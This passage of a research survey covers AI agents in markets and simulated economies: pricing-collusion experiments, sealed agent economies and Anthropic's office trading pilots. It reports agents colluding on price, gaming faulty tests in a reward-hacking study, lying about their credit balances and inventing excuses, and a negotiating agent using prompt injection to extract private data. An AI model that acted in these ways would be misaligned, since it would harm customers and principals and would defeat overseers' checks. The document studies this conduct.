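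| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simple learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that variety and competition solve much of the problem, but other experiments are less encouraging. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four agents in each market, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with as little reasoning as possible. Markets of Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini markets 72%, and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none, but customers didn't benefit, because the agents charged even more than a monopoly would and drove buyers away.

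Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Only markets with one agent from each company were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets containing Gemini agents tended to be more collusive, because Gemini opened with the highest prices and the others followed, staying a few cents below. Gemini earned the least of the three models that profited from high prices, so an investigator who looked only at profits would miss that Gemini had raised prices.

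The information an agent sees may matter more than the model it runs on. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using language models in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. When each agent saw the full record of past prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every period, customers kept 15% of the possible gains. When each agent instead got a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 periods and chose a range of prices for the software to draw from, customers kept 95%.

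Bichler and colleagues tested each difference separately in a market with less similar products. Choosing a range of prices instead of one had no effect. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the rise above the competitive price, as did summarising the record. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

Hiding rivals' prices from agents did not always keep prices low. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price learned from its own sales that charging more was profitable, because the rival kept returning to a high price. The agent earned 71% of the profit, and both sellers' prices stayed well above cost. High prices also appeared in single runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, so the problem has not disappeared with newer models.

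Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, let sellers send one another messages. GPT-4.1 sellers who could talk coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but the effect on actual trades was less clear. The average price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, with overlapping margins of error. The sellers who talked made less profit on average because their higher asking prices led to fewer sales.

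Pressure from management had a larger effect. The average price rose to $96.26 when the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that failed to maintain healthy margins.

### Rules that bring prices down

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but evidence that this works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion in markets where agents chose how much to produce, but outside enforcement did. In Agrawal and colleagues' auction, a warning that regulators were watching lowered the average price to $86.24. When sellers got both the warning and the chief executive's threat, the average was $96.16, almost the same as with the threat alone, so a warning may fail when a company is pushing its agent hardest.

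Garra tested a warning and two stronger measures on agents given the instructions that had produced the highest prices. Without any of these measures, the average price was $1.73, compared with a competitive price of $1.47. Warning the agents that someone was monitoring the market lowered the average to $1.58. Deducting a penalty from their profits when they kept prices high lowered it to $1.51, although they weren't told how the penalty worked. Adding a third seller that picked prices at random around the original competitive price lowered it to $1.33, slightly below the competitive price of $1.38 for three sellers.

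Each of these averages comes from only seven runs. The penalty is also easier to use in a simulation, where the operator can calculate the competitive price from the demand formula. In an open market, a regulator would have to estimate that price, and with a bad estimate could punish a shop whose costs had gone up. A sandbox operator could more easily add a seller or limit what agents see, but should then test the whole market again. Bichler and colleagues found that the effects of hiding prices differed between rivals.

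### Are high prices collusion?

Everyone in this debate accepts that the simulations produce high prices, but they disagree about the cause. As Lee notes, to establish collusion, competition law generally requires an agreement between sellers, and economists usually look for something that makes undercutting unprofitable, such as the threat of a price war.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt Calvano and colleagues' market and trained 1,024 pairs of programs. They got the same high prices, and in 1,013 pairs, when one program was forced to undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price. But in 960 pairs the rival also cut its price after a forced price increase, which punishment would not explain. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from any starting point, so their recovery after an undercut is weak evidence of punishment.

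The researchers also calculated the best way to exploit each partner once learning had stopped. A single undercut usually didn't raise profits, but a well-planned series of prices raised them by 17.5% on average. The programs had never learned to break the supposed agreement in this more profitable way. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained separately, the rise above the competitive price shrank by 80%. This suggests that the programs had settled into a habit with one partner rather than learned a general strategy of punishing rivals.

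Calvano and colleagues have defended their view in later work that the programs keep prices high through punishment. Part of their argument is that prices depend on how much weight the programs give to future profits, as this explanation predicts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that such programs can sustain high prices with punishment under some conditions and without it under others.

The critique applies less directly to language models, which don't need to train together. Lee's agents came from different companies and still raised prices within 200 periods, so a habit formed in joint training can't explain the increase. Fish and colleagues' experiment with altered notes suggests that fear of a price war is part of the explanation. Such fear is closer to what economists mean by collusion, although an agent can fear a price war without intending to start one.

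In auctions, a poorly chosen benchmark can make competitive prices look like collusion. Agrawal and colleagues counted prices above $90 as higher than competitive. But their five buyers would each pay up to $100 for a unit and their five sellers would each accept $80, so supply equals demand at every price in between. A price of $96 is bad for buyers, but it isn't by itself evidence of collusion. Struski and colleagues add that agents may miss the competitive price because they trade badly. They also saw agents lower their asking prices by a cent at a time, which Agrawal and colleagues had treated as a possible signal between colluding sellers.

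Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers whatever the reasoning behind them, and that the authorities judge human sellers by their conduct too. This position is reasonable for someone running a sandbox, because a rule that lowers prices is useful even if nobody knows why they were high, though a court deciding whether to punish a company for its agent's prices would need to know more.

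## What agents do in sealed simulated economies

In most of the simulated markets so far, a customer's agent received some money, spent it, and the run ended. In an economy, one agent's spending is another agent's income, which pays for purchases in other markets. A change in one market can therefore spread to the others, or fail to spread because an agent keeps the money it receives.

Suppose tourists spend an extra $100 in a town's restaurants. The owners pay out a share $w$ of their extra takings as wages, and the workers spend a share $c$ of their extra wages in the same restaurants. Each round of spending is $w \times c$ times the one before, so total takings rise by

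$$\frac{\$100}{1 - wc}.$$

If the owners pay out half and the workers spend 60% of that, takings rise by about $143, compared with $100 if the owners keep everything.

Few simulations of language-model agents contain this whole loop. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* notes that most simulated societies study opinions and conversations, and that their prices seldom come from supply and demand. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) finds that economic simulations are often limited to two-agent markets with fixed rules. *AgentEconomist* (2026) has a more complete design. It links households, firms, a government and a bank through labour and goods markets, so researchers can trace a policy's effects from one market to the next.

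### Taxes on simulated workers

Researchers tested economic policy on simulated agents before language models could serve as the agents. In *The AI Economist* (2020), a program learned tax rates that raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with an untaxed economy. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) describe the system more fully in a journal paper of the same name. Agents gather wood and stone, trade them in a double auction, and build houses for coins. Both the agents and the program that sets taxes learn by trial and error. With four agents, the learned taxes scored 8% higher than a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez on one measure of welfare and 12% higher on another. High-earning agents learned to bunch their income into certain years to pay less tax.

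The simulation also showed a shock spreading from one agent to others. When the tax rate on high incomes rose, the two least skilled agents became poorer, although they earned too little to pay it. The most skilled builder had bought less wood and stone, so the others sold less and at lower prices. Saez's formula misses this effect because it assumes that people respond to taxes independently of one another. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless say that their results are not ready for use in real policy.

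Language models later took over the roles of both workers and tax planner. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, simulated 100 workers with biographies based on US census data, and had another agent set their taxes. They say in their abstract that this planner improved on Saez's approach, but in both of their detailed comparisons it did worse than the Saez-based taxes. In the larger comparison, it raised welfare by 93% over US federal tax rates, compared with 114% for the Saez-based schedule. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner beat Saez's formula in a different simulation. Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In one run with three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

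The agents in these studies stand in for human taxpayers, so the results are useful for policy only if the agents behave like people. Researchers can check this in some cases. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) compares language-model depositors with people in a laboratory experiment, and reports that attempts to tune the agents made them less realistic. In an economy built for AI agents, however, the agents are the real participants, so the builder needs to know how their behaviour differs from people's, if it does.

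### A town where the money stopped moving

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) studies 100 agents in a simulated copy of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The simulation had 762 businesses. The agents could work shifts, buy food, pay one another and start conversations. Some owned businesses and could change their prices and wages. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download, and lasted two simulated weeks. Money could enter or leave only through a tourist account and a government account, so the researchers could trace every rupee.

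They compared runs with few tourists and runs with many. The "12× shock" they describe is the difference between these separate runs.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists arriving per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any trade | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
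| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Share of menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

More businesses made sales and each sold more, but the differences in wages and repricing were small enough to be due to chance. Workers received only about 7,000 of the more than one million rupees in extra revenue, so their share, $w$, was about 0.007.

The agents changed a price only about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions, so part of the explanation is that they rarely used their power to change prices. But the menu prices were also sticky by design, and nothing in the software tied a business's revenue to its workers' pay. The study can't separate these causes, and Regmi and colleagues don't conclude that the agents were irrational. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but they did not test this.

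The design of the market probably explains a good deal. Prices in the AI Economist's double auction changed with the bids, but in the town they changed only when an owner changed them. The AI Economist's agents had also trained for up to a billion steps, while the town's agents had no such training in running a business.

Agents also spent little of the money given to them directly. One day into some of the runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of the typical agent's wealth. Thirteen days later, they held 96.7% of it. On average, they had spent 200 rupees more than the other agents, or 4% of the grant, and that difference could be due to chance. With $c$ at 0.04 and $w$ at 0.007, an extra $100 from tourists would raise total takings by $100.03.

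Regmi and colleagues contrast this with people, who typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because studies of people usually follow their spending for months. The agents may also have had little to buy, since food is the only purchase named among their actions. Still, anyone planning to stimulate an agent economy by handing out credits should first check that the agents will spend them.

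The longer runs gave different results for wealth. Regmi and colleagues ranked the agents by wealth at the start and end of each run and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

| Length of run | Runs | Correlation of wealth rankings | Agents who moved to a different fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% |
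| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% |

A researcher who stopped after two weeks would have concluded that the rich stayed rich and the poor stayed poor. The 26-week figure comes from a single run, but all four 12-week runs showed more movement than any of the two-week runs. The tourism runs also lasted only two weeks, so wages might have caught up later.

Replacing Qwen with gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 23% and increased movement between fifths by 62%. But gpt-oss-20b's economic actions failed more than twice as often, so some of the difference may reflect trouble with the software rather than different economic choices. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, although only six matched pairs of runs tested this at each level of demand.

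### Work, scarcity and power

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) supplied much less than the town's shops, jobs and menus, to see which economic relations agents would form by themselves. Each of their worlds has six identical agents and lasts up to 25 days. An agent starts with 38 units of energy, loses 3 a day plus 0.08 each time it calls its model, and shuts down when it runs out. Three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, are the only source of new energy. The agents can send messages, hold elections and give each other energy, but nobody tells them to trade, lend or keep promises.

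Energy was very scarce. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, the agents solved only 62 puzzles in total and lasted about 11 days on average, while an agent that never called its model would have lasted about 12 days.

Zhang and Shang changed one rule at a time and kept the rest of the world the same. In the standard version, the winner of each election decides who gets the puzzles. In another, the winner has no power and the software assigns puzzles at random. Three more versions keep the winner's power. One removes the instruction to survive, another replaces political words with neutral ones, and the third makes energy symbolic, so running out has no effect.

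| Version | Worlds | Energy transfers | Transfers that kept an agent running | Loans | Promises of work | Votes traded for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner assigns work | 6 | 52 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Software assigns work | 6 | 34 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral words | 4 | 47 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Symbolic energy | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 5 |

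Changing the rules affected agents' behaviour much more than changing the wording did. Agents promised work only when the election winner had work to give, and rescued each other only when running out of energy had consequences. One agent offered another a puzzle in return for its vote, won the election, and gave all three puzzles to others. It later wrote that it had broken its promise.

Giving the elected allocator real power raised inequality among the agents by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines inequality in work and in energy. But compared with the lottery, it left puzzles unassigned on 2.7 fewer days and shortened the longest period that any agent went without work by 1.5 days.

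Zhang and Shang argue that when energy becomes symbolic, agents stop helping each other survive and compete for work instead. Their figures support a weaker claim, because nearly all of the fall in transfers came from the GPT worlds and the whole increase in promises came from the DeepSeek worlds. Neither family of models clearly switched from transfers to promises. Agents with symbolic energy also never shut down, so they had more than twice as long to make promises, which probably explains some but not all of the increase.

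One more world had no puzzles, and its agents made no transfers. Zhang and Shang take this as evidence that exchange needs production. However, this was only one world, and its agents still had energy when a limit on model calls shut them down, so they may have made no transfers because none of them needed more energy.

The counts in the table are reliable because Zhang and Shang checked messages against the records of votes, assignments and balances. A text search alone found 169 possible promises, but many were requests or hypothetical offers, and only 54 met the stricter test.

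Checking claims matters to the agents too, because they can gain by pretending to be poor if the poorest receive help. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran towns of ten agents for 15 days each. The towns took in live news and weather, so they were not fully sealed, but their credits stayed inside. In the town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, no agent stole from or attacked another, but the records show 18 confirmed cases of deception. In nearly all of them, an agent asked for credits while falsely claiming to have none. An operator could prevent this lie by letting agents verify each other's balances.

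### How conduct spreads through a population

An agent's behaviour may also depend on which other agents are in the simulation. Akkil and colleagues found that agents on Grok 4.1 Fast broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when every agent in the town used that model, but in 0.4% when the town also included agents on other models. Each figure comes from a single run, and the Grok-only population died out within four days, so the two rates cover very different periods.

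Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the spread of misconduct more directly. The agents wrote software in a work setting rather than a market, with no customers, prices or money. Each received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited cheating, such as writing code that just returned the answer the test expected. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the fault.

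Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 others were always honest. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on one problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

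Some of the cheating started without the planted agent. In the first round, only its six neighbours could have seen its code, but 11% of the remaining agents cheated, or about 21 per network. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests why. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, although none had seen another agent do it. The problem also mattered, since no agents cheated in the networks that worked on a different one.

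Vaid's experiments with small teams give stronger evidence about the cause, because they changed only what the agents saw. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but agents who then saw the cheats could still learn how to do them, and 34% of these agents cheated.

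Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to trade. Vaid's agents could read each other's code, whereas a seller with a profitable trick has a reason to hide it from competitors. But the profit also gives competitors more reason to copy the trick if they discover it.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was still unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, but most agents still copied what they had seen.

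## Office markets where agents trade real goods for people

In Anthropic's two office markets, agents traded on behalf of real people, unlike in the simulated markets and towns, where a bad purchase affected no one. In Project Deal, which ran for a week in December 2025, Claude agents traded employees' belongings. In a sequel called Project Swap, they exchanged employees' books. Both markets were small and friendly, but participants could judge whether they wanted what their agents had got them.

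### How Project Deal worked

Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes, and Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for that person's agent. Some participants specified how their agent should come across. One employee wanted to seem nice to colleagues and not like a haggler, while another asked for hard bargaining and low opening offers. A third, Rowan, wanted an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

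Software then picked agents on Slack at random and gave each a turn to act. Rowan's agent posted that it wanted a bike and could spend up to $100, a limit few human buyers would reveal in their first message. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repair for $75. Rowan's agent countered with $55, and they settled on $65.

The agents never went back to their principals for advice or approval. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, and not every deal involved an object. One agent offered a free day with its principal's dog, another accepted, and the two employees honored the agreement.

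### What could cross the boundary

Participants exchanged goods and settled payments only after trading had ended. Each received a gift card for $100 plus their sales minus their purchases, so someone whose agent sold $60 worth of goods and bought $35 worth would get $125. Because each purchase was another participant's sale, the cards would add up to the same total whatever prices the agents agreed. No agent had a bank account or payment card, so a trick that emptied an account could not have worked.

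Employees stated their preferences only once, in the interview. They could watch two of the trading channels on Slack, but they could not correct an agent that had misunderstood them. The market also excluded strangers and companies. A seller who lied about a bike would have had to hand it over to a colleague, which probably kept people more honest than an open market would.

### One real market and three copies

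Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, belongings and interviews. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Participants learned which one after completing a survey about all four, and then they exchanged the goods.

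The real market gave people a reason to take the interview seriously. Someone who carelessly agreed to sell a bike for $5 might have had to do so. If all the markets had been hypothetical, they could have offered things they would never give up, and nobody would have found out. The same interview supplied the instructions for all four markets, so this incentive also applied to the preferences used in the three copies. Experimental economists do something similar when they ask people to make several choices and then pay out on only one.

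Because Project Deal ran copies of its market, the same bike could be sold four times, with the same seller and buyer but different models. In an ordinary market, a researcher who sees one agent get $65 for a bike and another get $38 for a different bike can't tell whether the agent or the bike made the difference. Every agent in the real market ran on Opus, so no employee lost real money by having the weaker model.

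One weakness of this method is that participants had little reason to think hard about how they ranked the four sets of results, because the ranking didn't affect what they took home. They also didn't know which set was real, so they had no reason to favour it. Another weakness is that any mistake in the interview carried over to all four agents. If someone forgot to mention that they hate science fiction, all four agents lacked that information.

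There were also only four market runs. Random assignment within the two mixed markets allows a fair comparison between Opus users and Haiku users, who traded alongside each other. The runs provide much weaker evidence about how all-Opus markets compare with mixed ones, because there were only two of each.

### What the stronger model was worth

The main comparisons are between results for the same person or item. For example, a participant who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other brought the same belongings to both, so the attractiveness of those belongings can't explain a difference in the number of deals. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

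| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.63 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Sale price of 44 items that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Sale price, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Purchase price, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

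Two extra deals is a big difference, since the average participant in the real market took part in 5.4, counting both purchases and sales. But giving everyone Opus wouldn't necessarily add two deals per person. Only one agent can buy a particular snowboard, so some of the extra deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users.

The price differences are also large for such cheap goods. The median item sold for $12 and the average was $20.05, so an Opus buyer saved about 12% of the average price. In one case, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several interested agents bid up its $60 asking price. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

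The figures of $2.68 and $2.45 come from all 782 deals across the four markets, but in practice they depend on the 161 items that sold at least twice. Anthropic warns that they may overstate the effect of the model, because only completed deals have a price. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 reflects finding those buyers rather than bargaining with them. The seller earns the same amount in either case, but the difference matters to a researcher who wants to know what Opus is good at.

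The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller dealt with a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both agents ran on Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, but the two averages cover different sets of items, and the Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive things.

For a participant who made three sales and two purchases through Haiku, the estimated loss on prices is

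$$3 \times \$2.68 + 2 \times \$2.45 = \$12.94.$$

Most of this is a transfer to the other side of the deal. But when a deal is missed and nobody else buys the item, both sides lose.

### Did people notice?

Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals closed by Opus and 4.06 for those closed by Haiku. Opus users rated their satisfaction with their deals 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.378). Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

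An average fairness score near 4, the middle of the scale, doesn't prove that people found most deals fair. The two ends of the scale represent unfairness to opposite sides, so deals that were too good for one side and deals that were too good for the other can average out to 4.

The survey also asked participants to treat everything they had bought and sold in each market as a bundle, and to rank the bundles. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle. This difference is not significant (p = 0.345), but with so few people, significance would have required at least 20 to prefer the same model's bundle. If two-thirds of people preferred what Opus got them, a test with 28 people would fail to detect it more than half the time. The survey therefore found no sign that people noticed a difference, but it was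 too small to rule out that they did.

Still, it is plausible that they didn't. A person who gets $38 for a broken bike has no obvious way to know that another agent would have got $65. The participants were better placed than most people, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets side by side, whereas in ordinary life nobody sees the deals a different agent would have made.

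Another reading is that some people noticed and didn't care. Someone who got rid of a bulky bike and came home with a book they wanted may not mind that the prices could have been a few dollars better. In that case the price gap overstates how much worse off they felt.

### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Participants who asked their agents to bargain aggressively got little from it. Their items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Their sold items went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for that, Anthropic estimates the gain at about $1, which was not significant either. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which was also not a significant difference.

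But people chose their own instructions, so this comparison is weaker than the one between models. Those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, such as caring more about money or owning goods that were harder to price. Claude also decided who counted as aggressive by reading the interview transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is in some tension with 2025 research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that the way people prompt their agents affects how well the agents perform.

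Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, told Claude in a short chat what they like to read, and sent an agent onto a trading floor to trade the book for one they would like more. The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

There were 201 participants, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles*. Half of the agents had orders to be ruthless, and the other half also had to consider whether everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, but this left their principals only slightly worse off. Ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than those running on Haiku, a difference six times as large.

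That ratio depends on which models and instructions the researchers compared. Opus and Haiku were near opposite ends of the range Anthropic sold, whereas the two sets of instructions differed mainly in whether the agent should also consider other people. More varied instructions might have made more difference. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports on a study by Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School. Across more than 180,000 negotiations between agents over matters such as jobs and leases, warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones.

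According to Clubic, one of the most effective agents in Vaccaro's study used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that made the other agent reveal private information. Nobody in the office markets seems to have told an agent to attack the other side this way, which is very different from telling it to haggle harder. The safest conclusion is that a line or two about bargaining style does little for an agent that already knows what its principal wants and how much they will pay.

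### What the agents didn't know

One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned. Their agent had worked out what kind of thing they liked, found one for sale and closed the deal, so by the usual measures it had done well. But it had no information that a second snowboard would be useless to them, and it had no way to ask.

When agents lacked information about their principals, they sometimes made it up. During the negotiation over the dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. This false excuse did no harm, but an agent that invented a detail about a bike's brakes could cause an accident, and its principal might be held responsible.

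Project Swap measured how well agents knew the preferences of the people they traded for. Each participant ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the one the participant's agent had produced from a chat of about five minutes. Anthropic reports that the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, which it calls surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

Ten books make 45 pairs. An agent that guessed at random would get half of them right, or 22 or 23, and 61% is about 27. A standard way to express this is to subtract the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order,

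$$0.61 - 0.39 = 0.22,$$

where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The agents were therefore a little over a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect match. A perfect match may be out of reach for anyone, since people might rank ten unfamiliar books differently if they did it again a week later.

The agents traded well once they were on the floor, according to Anthropic, and the market fell short mainly because of what they didn't know about their participants. To see how this can happen, let $W^*$ be the value to people of the best possible allocation of books, $\hat{W}$ the value to them of the allocation that looks best according to their agents, and $W$ the value to them of the allocation they actually end up with. Then

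$$W^* - W = (W^* - \hat{W}) + (\hat{W} - W).$$

The first bracket is the loss from missing information, which would remain even if the agents traded perfectly. The second is the loss from poor trading.

Here is an invented example with three people and three books. Each person's favourite is worth 2 points, their second choice 1 and their last choice 0.

| Person | True order | Order according to the agent |
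|---|---|---|
| Maya | Thriller, history, poetry | History, thriller, poetry |
| Omar | History, poetry, thriller | Poetry, history, thriller |
| Lena | Poetry, thriller, history | Thriller, poetry, history |

Each agent has two of the three pairs of books in the right order, or 67%, which is better than the agents in Project Swap managed. If they trade perfectly, Maya gets the history book, Omar the poetry and Lena the thriller. The market scores 6 points out of 6 by the agents' rankings, which list these books as everyone's favourites, but the true score is 3 because each person has actually received their second choice. Better bargaining couldn't have raised the true score, because every agent got the book it was trying to get.

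The example also shows why researchers need a record of people's preferences that doesn't come from the agent. In Project Deal, the agents' instructions and most of what the researchers knew about people's wishes came from the same interview, so the duplicate snowboard would have looked like a success if the buyer had not turned up to collect it. In Project Swap, the researchers could check the agents against the participants' own rankings.

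According to Clubic, the scores for ruthlessness and for Opus were based on Claude's ranking of the books, so an agent that gained 0.12 had got a book that Claude thought its principal would prefer. If an agent's ranking is right for 61% of pairs, then out of every 100 swaps for a book it ranks higher, 61 leave the principal with a better book and 39 with a worse one, a net gain of 22. Agents are probably right more often when they think one book is much better than another, so the real figure may be higher. Even so, a stronger model probably helps the principal less than it appears to on Claude's scale.

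These results suggest putting more effort into finding out what people want, either through a longer interview or by letting agents ask during the negotiation. A single question would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. But agents need to choose when to ask, because people who get too many requests stop reading them carefully. The Financial Times has reported that Anthropic is consulting law firms about this and other questions. According to Realtid's summary, the company has looked at how often an agent should check in with its principal, and at having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. A signed document would make it clearer who had authorised what, but it could omit the fact that someone already owns a snowboard just as easily as the interview did.

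### Could better agents widen inequality?

Tomašev and colleagues list greater inequality among the main risks of a large, open agent economy, and Project Deal provides some data on that risk. Every participant had the same $100 budget, and the estimates compare the same people and goods under different models, so differences in wealth can't explain the gap between models. Anthropic asks whether such advantages might reinforce or compound existing inequalities, and whether people would know they were at a disadvantage.

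Stronger agents already tend to cost more. Clubic reports that OpenAI restricts its personal agents running on GPT-6 Astra to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and that Meta charges for use of its Muse agent beyond a free allowance.

A subscription fee favours people who trade a lot. Suppose a better agent saves 12% on negotiated purchases, as in Project Deal, and costs an extra $20 a month. It pays for itself only if its user spends more than about $164 a month on things with a negotiable price. At an extra $200 a month, the threshold is about $1,640. People who spend more than that would get lower prices by buying the better agent, while the rest would rationally keep the weaker one. But the 12% comes from cheap second-hand goods, and nobody knows whether it would hold for a car or a year's rent.

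If everyone upgraded from Haiku to Opus, most of the price advantage would disappear. By Anthropic's estimates, an Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45, so an item traded between two Opus agents would cost 23 cents more than the same item traded between two Haiku agents. Both sides would pay for a better model and get almost the same price. They might still benefit if the better agents found trades that the weaker ones missed.

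Agents might also reduce inequality. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that they could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. Project Deal can't test this, because none of its four markets had people bargaining for themselves. Haiku users did worse than Opus users but may have done better than they would have without an agent, especially if they dislike haggling or would never have got round to listing their items. In Anthropic's survey of participants, 46% said they would pay for an agent like theirs. Vaccaro also warned that differences in bargaining power could grow if the people with the most resources get the strongest agents first.

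Anthropic calls Project Deal a pilot with a self-selected group, and says that it did not design the experiment to explore in depth how such inequality might arise. It also did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, so the office market may have understated the problem. In Magentic Marketplace, planted instructions worked mostly on the weaker models, and someone whose agent is easy to fool could lose far more than $13 to strangers.

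Both models in Project Deal are now about a year old. A cheap model in late 2026 may bargain better than Opus 4.5 did, but inequality depends on the gap between the agents that meet in the market, and Project Swap found that the model still mattered in September 2026. Two experiments now support the advantage of a stronger model over a weaker one, both of them on Anthropic's own staff and models. In 2025, Zhu, Sun and colleagues reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiation. There is much less evidence that people fail to notice this advantage, and a one-week market with a fresh $100 for everyone could not have shown whether small losses add up to lasting inequality.

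If people can't tell when their agent is doing badly, someone else has to check. According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with human representatives. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

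A sandbox operator could also re-run a simulated copy of the market with a stronger model representing one user, then tell that user how the result would have differed. Doing this 30 times for each of 69 users would take 2,070 runs, so an operator would probably check only a sample. The re-runs would also repeat anything the original agent had misunderstood about its user, so the operator would still have to ask the user whether the agent had been trying to buy the right things.

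## Shops run by an agent, from simulation to the street

The agents in the office markets each made a few trades for one person and then stopped. Running a shop is a longer job, because a bad order can leave money tied up in unsold stock for weeks. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has given this job to agents in a simulation, then in offices, and then in a San Francisco store. Most of these agents sell to people or to simulated customers whose purchases are set by a formula, rather than to other agents, so the shops are not full sandbox economies. But the agents do roughly the same task in each setting as the settings become more open to the outside world.

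### A simulated vending machine

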